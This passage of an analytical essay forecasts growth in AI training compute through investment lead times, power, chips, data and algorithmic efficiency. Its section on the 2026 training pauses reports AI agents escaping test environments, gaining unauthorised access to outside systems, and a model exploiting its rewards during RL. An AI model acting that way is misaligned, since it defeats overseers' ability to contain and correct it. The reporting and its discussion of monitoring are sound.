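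It applies the rule to OpenAI, which by its estimate had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2x a year. At that rate a tenfold increase takes log 10 / log 2.2 ≈ 2.9 years. With the extra year it takes 3.9 years, or growth of 10^(1/3.9) ≈ 1.8x a year. These growth rates are for the dollar value of compute. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year, OpenAI's computing power would grow about 2.5x a year with the delays and 3.1x without them.

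Epoch AI's own estimate is a longer delay, with a trillion-dollar cluster slipping from around 2030 on the current trend to around 2035. The rule gives an earlier date if each extra year counts only once. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 tenfold increases. At 2.2x a year, OpenAI would reach it in 5.3 years, in late 2030, and the rule would add only 1.8 years.

The essay also says that the delays accumulate, and a stronger version of the rule does lead to 2035. Suppose that investors approve an increase of 2.2x in each round and that a round takes one year at first. If every later round has to wait for all the lead time added so far, a round takes 1 + x years once compute has grown by x tenfold increases. The time needed to reach that point is

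t = (x + x²/2) / log₁₀ 2.2

For x = 1.82, t is 10.2 years, so the cluster arrives in late 2035. This calculation is a reconstruction, but it matches the published date. It implies that growth keeps falling instead of settling at 1.8x per year. Growth would slow to about 1.5x per year after the first tenfold increase and 1.3x per year by the time the cluster costs a trillion dollars.

The size of the extra lead time is also uncertain. Most of the essay assumes a year for each tenfold increase, but a passage on its possible errors says that the extra lead time might be 4 months "instead of 8 months".

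| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Yearly growth, if it counts once | Trillion-dollar cluster, if it counts once | Trillion-dollar cluster, if it delays every later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.2x | 2030 | 2030 |
| 4 months | 2.0x | 2031 | 2032 |
| 8 months | 1.9x | 2032 | 2034 |
| 12 months | 1.8x | 2032 | 2035 |

All the delays in the table slow growth only if investors wait for returns on one order before placing the next. A company that always orders three years ahead can still double its compute every year if it places each order before the last one has paid off. Developers have been doing something close to this. By September 2026 Anthropic had signed compute contracts worth more than seven years of its current revenue. That summer OpenAI joined a project for about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in Pike County, Ohio, as it announced in *Pacing our model development*.

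Epoch AI also gives reasons the delays could be shorter. Investors may learn to judge a model's value before its release, using better benchmarks or scaling laws for economic output. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, governments can intervene, and robots may eventually speed up construction. The best example of a short lead time is the first phase of Colossus, which xAI built in 122 days. A project of that size usually takes one to two years.

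Colossus shows that a determined company can build a cluster costing a few billion dollars much faster than the table suggests, but it is weaker evidence for larger sites. The company building the Abilene site expected to need two years to reach 1.2 gigawatts, and Epoch AI estimates a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion, a site of over 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown, though perhaps a smaller one than it calculated.

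The essay is about a developer's total compute. Epoch AI thought training compute could keep growing 5x a year for another one or two years if developers gave training a larger share of that total. On that view, longer lead times would start to slow the largest runs in 2026 or 2027.

### What suppliers can deliver

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) assumes that developers will spend hundreds of billions of dollars and estimates the largest training run that each physical constraint would allow by 2030. The last column of the table gives the years in which training compute growing 4.2x a year from GPT-4's level would reach the bottom and top of each range.

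| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP | When the trend reaches this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 2027–2029 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2028–2031 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 2029–2031 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 2028–2034 |
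| Latency | (a limit on speed) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2031–2033 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. The trend of 4.2x a year reaches that size in mid-2029, so growth could run into these limits slightly before the end of the decade. If GPT-6 Astra took about 10²⁷ FLOP, the largest run would have to grow 3.4x a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030.

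Epoch AI expected power to become the limit first. Its estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needs 1,700 watts, so all 16,000 need 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, that 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. The larger run would then need about 200 times as much power (5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3)), or roughly 6 gigawatts.

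The assumption that runs will get longer is the most doubtful of these. In 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI expected runs to lengthen by only 10 to 20 per cent a year, because developers want to adopt new methods quickly. They forecast that the largest run of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. A developer that can neither lengthen its runs nor find the extra power has to settle for a smaller run.

Generating electricity is easier than getting it through the grid. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, and Epoch AI estimated that power would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips by 2030. But in the United States a new transmission line takes about ten years, a new power plant waits about five years for a connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch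 AI expected them to be less of an obstacle in the current political climate. Some companies try to avoid the grid by taking power directly from a plant next door. When Amazon sought 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its data centre in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs.

Developers have since made plans that exceed Epoch AI's range for a single campus, which topped out at 5 gigawatts. The Ohio project is planned to reach 8 gigawatts, and OpenAI says it will cover its own energy and infrastructure costs. However, the full capacity is still only planned, and the project faces the same lead times for grid connections as other sites.

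A power shortage at one site need not stop a training run, because developers can spread the run over several sites. Each site processes part of a batch of training data, and the sites then exchange their updates to the model. Distance slows these exchanges, but Epoch AI calculated that a 300-day run spread across the United States would still have time for about 240 million of them, enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to travel round an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop linking the data centres, and each exchange needs two trips.

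The amount of data exchanged sets a tighter limit. With a single network switch of a type available in 2024, the sites would need about five seconds to exchange updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters, and the largest possible run would be 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Companies can raise that limit to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP by adding switches and fibre, at modest cost compared with the chips. Google has already trained models across several campuses.

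In 2024, the bottlenecks in making AI chips were high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, was more than doubling its packaging capacity that year and planned to expand it by 60 per cent a year through 2026. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that can supply data very quickly. Its makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026, and much of their growth came from converting production lines for ordinary memory. Epoch AI projected that the number of AI chips produced would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year.

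Growth since then fits that projection. The computing power of the chips sold has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024. If each chip gets 1.6x faster a year, as in Pilz and colleagues' data, the number of chips is growing about 1.6x a year. In late 2026, delayed deliveries led Microsoft to lower its spending plan, which suggests that supply is still tight, but The Information reported unsold servers and falling rents, which suggests weak demand.

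A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. Colossus 2, at 1.5 million, would have to grow 1.9x a year to reach that number by the end of 2030. Leading systems have grown faster, at 2.5x a year, so the target looks achievable if the chips and power arrive.

Data and latency look like less urgent limits. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text. If much of the available data turns out to be unusable, the trend in training compute could reach the low end of the estimated data limit in 2028. Model-generated data could help, but Epoch AI estimated that generating it would take about as much compute as training on it.

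Latency limits training because a model's layers must run one after another, which sets a minimum time for processing each batch. Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, but beyond a certain size they bring little benefit. Epoch AI's estimate of the latency limit is so high that a shortage of power or chips would almost certainly stop growth first.

### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately stopped parts of their training, mostly after AI agents had escaped test environments or gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems.

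| Developer and time | What stopped | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on its latest models intended for release | two weeks | smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, summer | its largest planned RL run | until 28 August | the run restarted |
| Anthropic, August | higher-risk RL environments | several weeks | most RL had resumed by 31 August |
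| OpenAI, September | RL and internal inference with frontier models | 11 days | both resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | pretraining of its next flagship model | at least six weeks | planned start in January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used the summer pause to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until engineers moved them to safer systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold after the large one restarted. The length and restart date of the September pause come from a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

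Anthropic had already lost some time before the summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February it discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began to exploit its rewards. In April it froze changes to its RL environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. It found problems in more than a tenth of the environments.

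*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong post about the summer pauses, points out that each company halted only the parts of its development process that it could not trust.

Anthropic's November delay was different because it held up a pretraining run and did not follow an incident. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wanted stronger safeguards before training the next generation of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work. Smaller research projects continue, which should make up for part of the delay. Anthropic did not delay the run for lack of money, since it had raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing on 19 November.

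### Whether a pause of weeks can change the trend

Suppose growth in training compute stops completely during a pause and then resumes at 4.2x a year. A two-week pause would make later runs about 5 per cent smaller than they would have been on the same date, because 4.2^(14/365) is about 1.06. A six-week pause would make them 15 per cent smaller. Estimates of training compute are far too imprecise to show differences this small. The pauses lasted only weeks, so they cannot explain why GPT-6 Astra may be about nine months behind the trend line.

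Even these percentages are probably too high, because companies keep building clusters while training is on hold. If Anthropic's hardware grows 2.5x a year, the company will have about 11 per cent more after a six-week delay and could start a run that much larger, so the delay would postpone the run without reducing its size.

The new safeguards have a more lasting effect. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses extra compute equal to about 20 per cent of the inference monitored. Inference makes up much of RL, since the model has to generate its attempts at each task. If the 20 per cent applied to an entire run, the same chips would do about 17 per cent less training, equivalent to six or seven weeks of growth on the 4.2x trend. This would be a one-time loss unless the share needed for monitoring kept rising.

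Repeated pauses could lower the growth rate itself. If developers lost six weeks in every cycle that would otherwise take a year, growth would fall from 4.2x to 3.6x a year. On 30 November, Amodei proposed that US law require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. If all growth stopped during these waits, the growth rate would fall to between 3.2x and 3.4x a year with one generation of models a year, and to between 2.6x and 2.9x with two.

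The actual effect would probably be much smaller. Amodei's rule would limit the use of a new model in research, but would not by itself stop a company from adding chips or training with the help of an older model.

Other proposals could delay the largest runs for longer. Amodei also suggested that the government have the power to block training. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, and a company that could not do so might have to wait indefinitely.

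Congress had passed none of these rules by the end of November, although the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, objects that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but small ones cannot.

Voluntary pauses depend on what competitors do. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, says pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her view,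 predicts that market pressure will influence how long such efforts last. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its current delay if its security work falls short in January. Extending the delay to six months would halve the size of its later runs compared with the trend, but only if the company also stopped adding computing power in the meantime.

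## Training efficiency: when the same result needs less compute

A company that learns to train the same model with a tenth of the compute can use a tenth of the cluster, or it can keep the whole cluster and train a model that would previously have needed ten times as much compute. The argument that a big enough breakthrough in algorithms would make large clusters unnecessary and end the growth of training compute assumes that companies would be content with the same model.

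### A simple model of demand

The following model is an illustration with assumed elasticities. Let p be the price of a unit of training compute and A algorithmic efficiency. A unit of effective compute (training compute × A) then costs p/A. Suppose that developers buy e per cent more of it whenever its price falls by 1 per cent. Then

effective compute = k × (p/A)^(−e)

where k covers everything else that affects demand, such as new uses for AI. Dividing by A gives the number of operations that developers actually pay for:

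training compute = k × A^(e − 1) × p^(−e)

A rise in efficiency lowers training compute only if e is below 1. If p stays the same, spending changes by the same factor as training compute. The table shows these changes for a tenfold gain in efficiency, and its last column converts the change into time on the 4.2x trend.

| Elasticity | Effective compute | Training compute | Position relative to the trend |
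|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all savings) | 1x | 0.1x | 1.6 years behind |
| 0.5 | 3.2x | 0.32x | 0.8 years behind |
| 1 | 10x | 1x | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32x | 3.2x | 0.8 years ahead |

A developer with a fixed budget has an elasticity of exactly 1, because it spends the same amount after the breakthrough and gets a better model. It would have to cut its budget to reduce its training compute.

Even the extreme case in the first row would have a limited effect on the trend. If developers used the whole gain to reduce compute, the largest run would shrink to a tenth of its planned size. At 4.2x growth a year, runs would reach the planned size after log 10 / log 4.2 ≈ 1.6 years. Later runs would stay 1.6 years behind schedule but grow as fast as before.

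A lasting slowdown would need efficiency to keep improving at a faster rate. Suppose efficiency had been improving 3x a year and this rate doubled permanently to 6x. Growth in training compute would fall from 4.2x to about 3.0x a year with an elasticity of 0.5, but rise to 5.9x with an elasticity of 1.5.

### How fast efficiency has improved

By the standard estimate, the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given performance falls by a factor of about three each year. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months. The total gain was about 22,000x. Larger training runs still contributed more to progress over the decade than better methods did.

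Newer estimates range from under 2x to about 60x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale and estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level was falling. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) looked for the models that had reached each of several benchmark scores with the least compute so far.

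Two other groups ran experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Anson Ho, who worked on the first two studies, reviewed much of this literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave his own best guess.

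| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho (2024) | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x (1.5x to 64x) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | models at the frontier of capability | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| Scher | cost of matching an earlier model, 2023–2025 | 16x (median) or about 60x (weighted mean) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments, extrapolated to the compute of 2023 | 2.1x |
| Patel and Han | small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57x |
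| Epoch AI (best guess) | all training, including RL | 10x (2x to 50x) |

Forecasts depend heavily on the estimate used for algorithmic progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines hardware progress of 1.5x a year, investment growth of 2.5x and better algorithms into growth in effective compute of about 10x a year, which it calls conservative. With 6x for algorithms, effective compute would grow more than 22x a year. After three years, the two forecasts would differ by a factor of 11. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives only a range for algorithmic efficiency, of 2x to 6x.

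### Why the estimates differ

Scher's figure is so high partly because he measures catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier. A developer that is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of Google's BERT model and used 3 per cent as much training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed. A developer at the frontier has no better model to copy, so it can't expect to cut its compute at Scher's rate.

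Scher's results also vary with the benchmark score, from about 2x a year to 30,000x. One reader objected that the results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with extra compute. Scher reran the analysis without those two models, and the weighted mean fell from 57x to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. He expected 20x for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 200x.

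The estimate of 6x has a different weakness. Ho and colleagues assume that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of a model's training methods and data. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, since these share methods and data. They had enough information for only three families, all from Meta, and the average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, where e is about 2.718.

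A small change in k greatly changes the estimated efficiency gain. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4x a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20x. A lower k means that extra compute brings less benefit, so better training must account for more of the observed progress. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

Much of the gain may also come from better data. Patel and Han compared 2019 with 2025 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a very small training run. Newer datasets alone had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and newer model designs had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. Together they improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, rather than the 44x that multiplying the separate gains would give. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall. The separate gains from the innovations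 they tested multiply to 21.7x, but the combined gain was only 7.9x. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers will therefore overestimate the total.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical forum post, reports that nanochat, a small open training project, matches GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. That means the cost fell by about 2.5x a year over roughly seven years. If cheaper hardware contributed 1.4x a year, efficiency contributed about 1.8x. This rough estimate is close to the results of the small experiments.

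### Gains that appear only at scale

The low figures from small experiments and the high figures from large models could both be right if some innovations save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency improved 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 for runs using 2023 levels of compute, but only about 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Two changes account for 88 per cent of the larger gain on a logarithmic scale. The move to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, is by far the more important of the two.

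The other is a correction to a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. An influential scaling law published in 2020 implied that most of any extra compute should go into making the model larger. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The old rule wasted little compute in small training runs but a larger share in bigger ones, and by 2023 the correction reduced the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 3.7.

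The size of these effects is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to more than 10²² FLOP. They did not test data or RL. Epoch AI takes the result seriously but notes that capabilities also rose in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data.

If efficiency gains do depend on scale, they are a poor reason to shrink a cluster, because a developer that cut its compute would lose some of those gains. Adding compute would also help more than it would have with the old methods. The measured rate of efficiency improvement could fall if training runs stopped growing, even if researchers kept having good ideas at the same pace.

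Patel and Han argue that model design contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. Large training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory, and much research has gone into preventing this. Such work makes little difference in small experiments, but developers could not have built the largest models without it.

Researchers may also need a lot of compute to discover the best methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past innovations, which found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But Barnett (2025) estimates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that researchers could have produced half of the innovations he catalogued with no more than eight H100 chips. These findings are compatible if most innovations take little compute to discover and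 the few with the largest effects take a lot.

### Why developers tend to reinvest the gain

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that everyone can train a better model with the same budget.

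Competition gives the leader a reason to use efficiency gains to improve performance (the performance effect) rather than to cut compute. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute, and both can use a tenfold efficiency gain. The rival can then train the leader's old model, so the leader loses its lead if it has cut its own compute by nine-tenths. Keeping its compute preserves the tenfold gap in effective compute, but the leader has to spend more to widen it.

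Leading developers have spent more on training even as methods have improved. Pilz and colleagues cite costs of about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. If better methods alone cut the cost of reaching a given quality threefold each year, a model of GPT-3's quality would have become 27 times cheaper over those three years. OpenAI instead spent about 20 times as much on a far better model.

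Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* makes the economic case for the claim in its title. Commentators often cite the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption, but Epoch AI considers the comparison misleading. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces overall consumption, and the effect varies between goods. More efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it, while more fuel-efficient cars have mostly saved money.

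Epoch AI's account depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to AI from other goods and labour when AI gets cheaper. If it is above 1, AI takes a growing share of all spending. All computing hardware is only about 0.6 per cent of US economic output, and for a good with such a small share, this elasticity is almost the same as e in the simple model above.

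Epoch AI argues that the price elasticity of demand for AI is likely to be above 1 because AI can replace human work. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US output, a hundred times the share spent on computing hardware. If AI could do all the work those wages pay for, businesses would have reason to spend much of their wage bill on compute instead.

As evidence, the essay points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during a period of rapid gains in efficiency. This shows that better algorithms don't always reduce spending, but it isn't enough to determine the elasticity. Suppose that efficiency improved 3x a year and price-performance 1.4x. If nothing else affected demand, training compute growth of 4.2x a year would imply an elasticity of about 1.8. But demand also grew because AI turned from a research subject into a product with hundreds of millions of users. An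 elasticity of 0.5 would fit the same data if k, the rest of demand, had grown about 6x a year. Growth that fast is hard to sustain, so an elasticity above 1 looks more likely, though the trends alone can't prove it.

According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in the year to November 2026, while compute capacity grew 2.6x. The remaining factor of about 1.8 presumably came from getting more work out of each unit of compute, and buyers did not respond to that gain by installing less.

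### When efficiency would reduce spending

The history of computers gives the best reason to doubt that efficiency gains will keep leading people to spend more on compute. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of more than a trillion, after inflation. Until 2000, people responded by spending a growing share of their income on computers, and this spending reached about 1 per cent of US output. After the dot-com crash the share fell, although computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated, as the mobile phone market later did because few people need a second phone. If most customers were satisfied with the AI they had, a model that ran on half the compute would mainly halve their bills.

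A similar change would follow if capabilities levelled off. Software has been able to read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody has a commercial reason to train a much larger model for that task. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Near the ceiling, further efficiency gains barely improve the leading developer's models, while smaller developers continue to catch up. General-purpose models were not near a ceiling in 2026, as benchmark scores and sales were still rising quickly, but individual uses could reach one much sooner. For example, a company that uses AI to sort customer emails may already have all the accuracy it needs.

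A shortage of data would also weaken the case for larger runs. A developer that reinvests an efficiency gain usually needs more text to train on. Patel and Han warn that filtering a fixed stock of text can bring only limited gains, and most of the datasets they compared are different selections from the same collection of web pages. Large models may also gain less from filtering than the small ones in the experiment, because they have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text. If model-generated data proved a poor substitute, extra compute would bring less benefit, and developers would have more reason to use efficiency gains to reduce compute instead of training larger models. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly too, so there would be less to save. RL partly avoids the problem because it depends less on text.

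Cheap copying is the most direct threat to the return on the largest training runs. At Scher's median rate of efficiency improvement, 16x a year, a rival could match a $1 billion run one year later for about $60 million, even if chips got no cheaper. The leader would have roughly a year to earn back its money before competitors offered something similar at a far lower price. If customers were willing to wait, the leader might stop funding such runs.

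But leaders can do a good deal to slow copying. They increasingly keep their methods secret, and they can build their models into products that customers are reluctant to leave. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a small lead can be valuable in law and financial trading.

Distillation mostly helps followers, so it lowers the reward for leading and does little for the leader. A better architecture also helps the leader if it still works in the largest training runs.

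### DeepSeek V3 and R1

In late December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model that anyone could download. The company reported that the final training run had taken 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that came to $5.6 million. This figure excluded earlier experiments and staff, and buying the chips would have cost far more.

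If its chips ran at the speed of an H100 and 40 per cent utilisation, DeepSeek-V3's training run would have used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta had used about ten times as much for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier, and V3 performed as well or better.

V3 attracted limited attention outside the industry at first. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many investors concluded that AI would need far fewer chips than they had assumed. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited the Jevons paradox in reply.

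The largest buyers of chips did not cut their spending plans. Meta had announced capex of $60–65 billion for 2025 three days before the fall, and in April it raised the range to $64–72 billion. In early February Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. Microsoft kept its plan to spend $80 billion on data centres in the year to June. In early February the four plans totalled a little under $320 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, and their plans for 2026 were about 77 per cent higher than that.

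So a public demonstration of much cheaper training did not lead to lower spending, even after buyers had more than a year to adjust. Applied strictly, the demand model implies that a tenfold gain with an elasticity of 0.5 would have reduced purchases by about two-thirds. Demand would have had to more than triple for other reasons to keep purchases level.

However, the gain was probably much smaller than tenfold for the leading developers. Epoch AI regards V3 as a continuation of the normal trend. The comparison with Meta's model may also exaggerate the gain, if that model was as inefficient as some readers of Scher's post believe. OpenAI released GPT-4 21 months before V3 and trained it with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times as much as V3. That is a reduction of about 2.5x a year, which somewhat understates DeepSeek's progress because V3 was the better model. Leading American developers had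 presumably made similar improvements in private and already included them in their budgets. DeepSeek's results therefore gave these chip buyers less reason for surprise than they gave investors, who had not expected them.

Epoch AI expects three of DeepSeek's methods to help at the largest scales, so a leading developer that adopted them would get more from its next big training run. One of them, multi-head latent attention, compresses the record that a model keeps of the text it has read. The other two improved how V3, a mixture-of-experts model, shares work among its parts.

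R1 itself added to demand for compute, because reasoning models need more inference. Companies' capital spending in 2025 therefore reflected new uses for chips as well as cheaper training, and the two effects are impossible to separate in the totals. The totals also cover compute for every purpose, so they could have risen even if the largest training runs had shrunk.

### GPT-5, a smaller run after a large gain

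OpenAI's models show more clearly how a breakthrough can affect the size of the largest training run. Epoch AI estimates the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10x on tests such as GPQA, which makes it a real example of the tenfold improvement in the demand model. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training. Its training compute was about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a comment on Scher's post. GPT-5, released that August, performed better on a range of benchmarks, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it was probably trained with less compute.

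For a few months, a leading developer responded to a large efficiency gain with a smaller run. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI did this because it was concentrating on scaling up the later stages of training, which it could do on a smaller model. In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably not repeat the reduction. If the unconfirmed figure of about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra is right, the prediction was correct, and OpenAI's largest run grew fivefold in the 19 months after GPT-4.5, or about 2.8x a year, which is slower than the long-run trend. The industry's largest known run never shrank, because xAI released the larger Grok 4 a month before GPT-5.

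## The Transformer as a test of the efficiency argument

Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, long enough ago to show how developers respond over many years to a very large improvement in training methods. The cases of DeepSeek and GPT-5 do not show this. Since the Transformer appeared, the training compute of the largest models has grown more than a thousandfold. EPRI treats this kind of history as a reason to expect further growth, writing that compute growth "has endured dramatic shifts in paradigms before". On this argument, a future breakthrough probably won't interrupt the trend, because one as large as the Transformer did not.

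### How the Transformer works

Before 2017 most language models were recurrent neural networks, usually of a type called the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers that it updates after each word:

summary after word t = f(summary after word t − 1, word t)

A computer can turn all the words into numbers at once, but it has to calculate the summaries in order, because each one depends on the one before. The tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the same is true of the backward pass, the stage of training that works out how to adjust the network. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and adding chips does not remove the delay caused by working in order. The summary also has a fixed size, so details from early in a long text tend to fade.

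Researchers had already reduced the fading by adding attention, a mechanism that lets a network look back at individual words. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. For each position in the text, a Transformer takes a weighted average over the positions it is allowed to look at:

output at position i = w(i,1) × v(1) + w(i,2) × v(2) + … + w(i,n) × v(n)

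Here v(j) is a list of numbers that represents word j, and the weight w(i,j) is large if word j matters for interpreting word i. In "The bridge that the engineers inspected collapsed", the model can connect "collapsed" directly with "bridge". The average doesn't depend on word order, so the Transformer adds a position code to each word.

Within a layer, none of these averages depends on another, so the chips can calculate them all at the same time. For a text of 1,000 words, a recurrent network with one layer has to take 1,000 steps in sequence, while a Transformer with 50 layers takes about 50, however long the text is. This works in training because the whole text is already available, so the model can be trained to predict every word at once. When the finished model writes something new, it still has to produce one word after another. But attention compares all pairs of positions, so the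 work grows with the square of the text's length. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 words increases the number of pairs from one million to four million.

AI chips perform thousands of calculations at once, which suits the Transformer. Developers could also keep chips busy with a recurrent network by processing many texts in parallel, but memory limits how many long texts they can process at once. The Transformer both reduced the operations needed for a given result and let developers use more chips on one run. Only the saving in operations could make training runs smaller, because being able to use more chips raises the amount of compute a developer can usefully buy.

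### How large the gain was

Researchers express the saving as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise to match the benefit of an innovation. Ho's 2024 analysis puts the Transformer's gain at 7.2x, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.3x to 45.7x. It compares 103 Transformers with 127 other models, mostly recurrent, and estimates that the Transformer lowers the removable error by 4.6 per cent. Error falls very slowly as compute rises, so matching even this small reduction would take about seven times the compute.

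On this estimate, the Transformer supplied about a fifth of the efficiency gains over nine years, measured on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. This fraction is uncertain because the total gain is uncertain. In the published version of Ho's paper, efficiency could take as long as 22 months to double. At that rate, the total gain over nine years would be only 30x, and the Transformer would account for more than half of it on the same scale.

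Ho's method could hardly have detected a gain that grows with scale, because it applies the same percentage reduction in error to Transformers of every size. Gundlach and colleagues instead trained small models of both kinds and fitted a separate curve to each:

removable error of an LSTM = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

removable error of a Transformer = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

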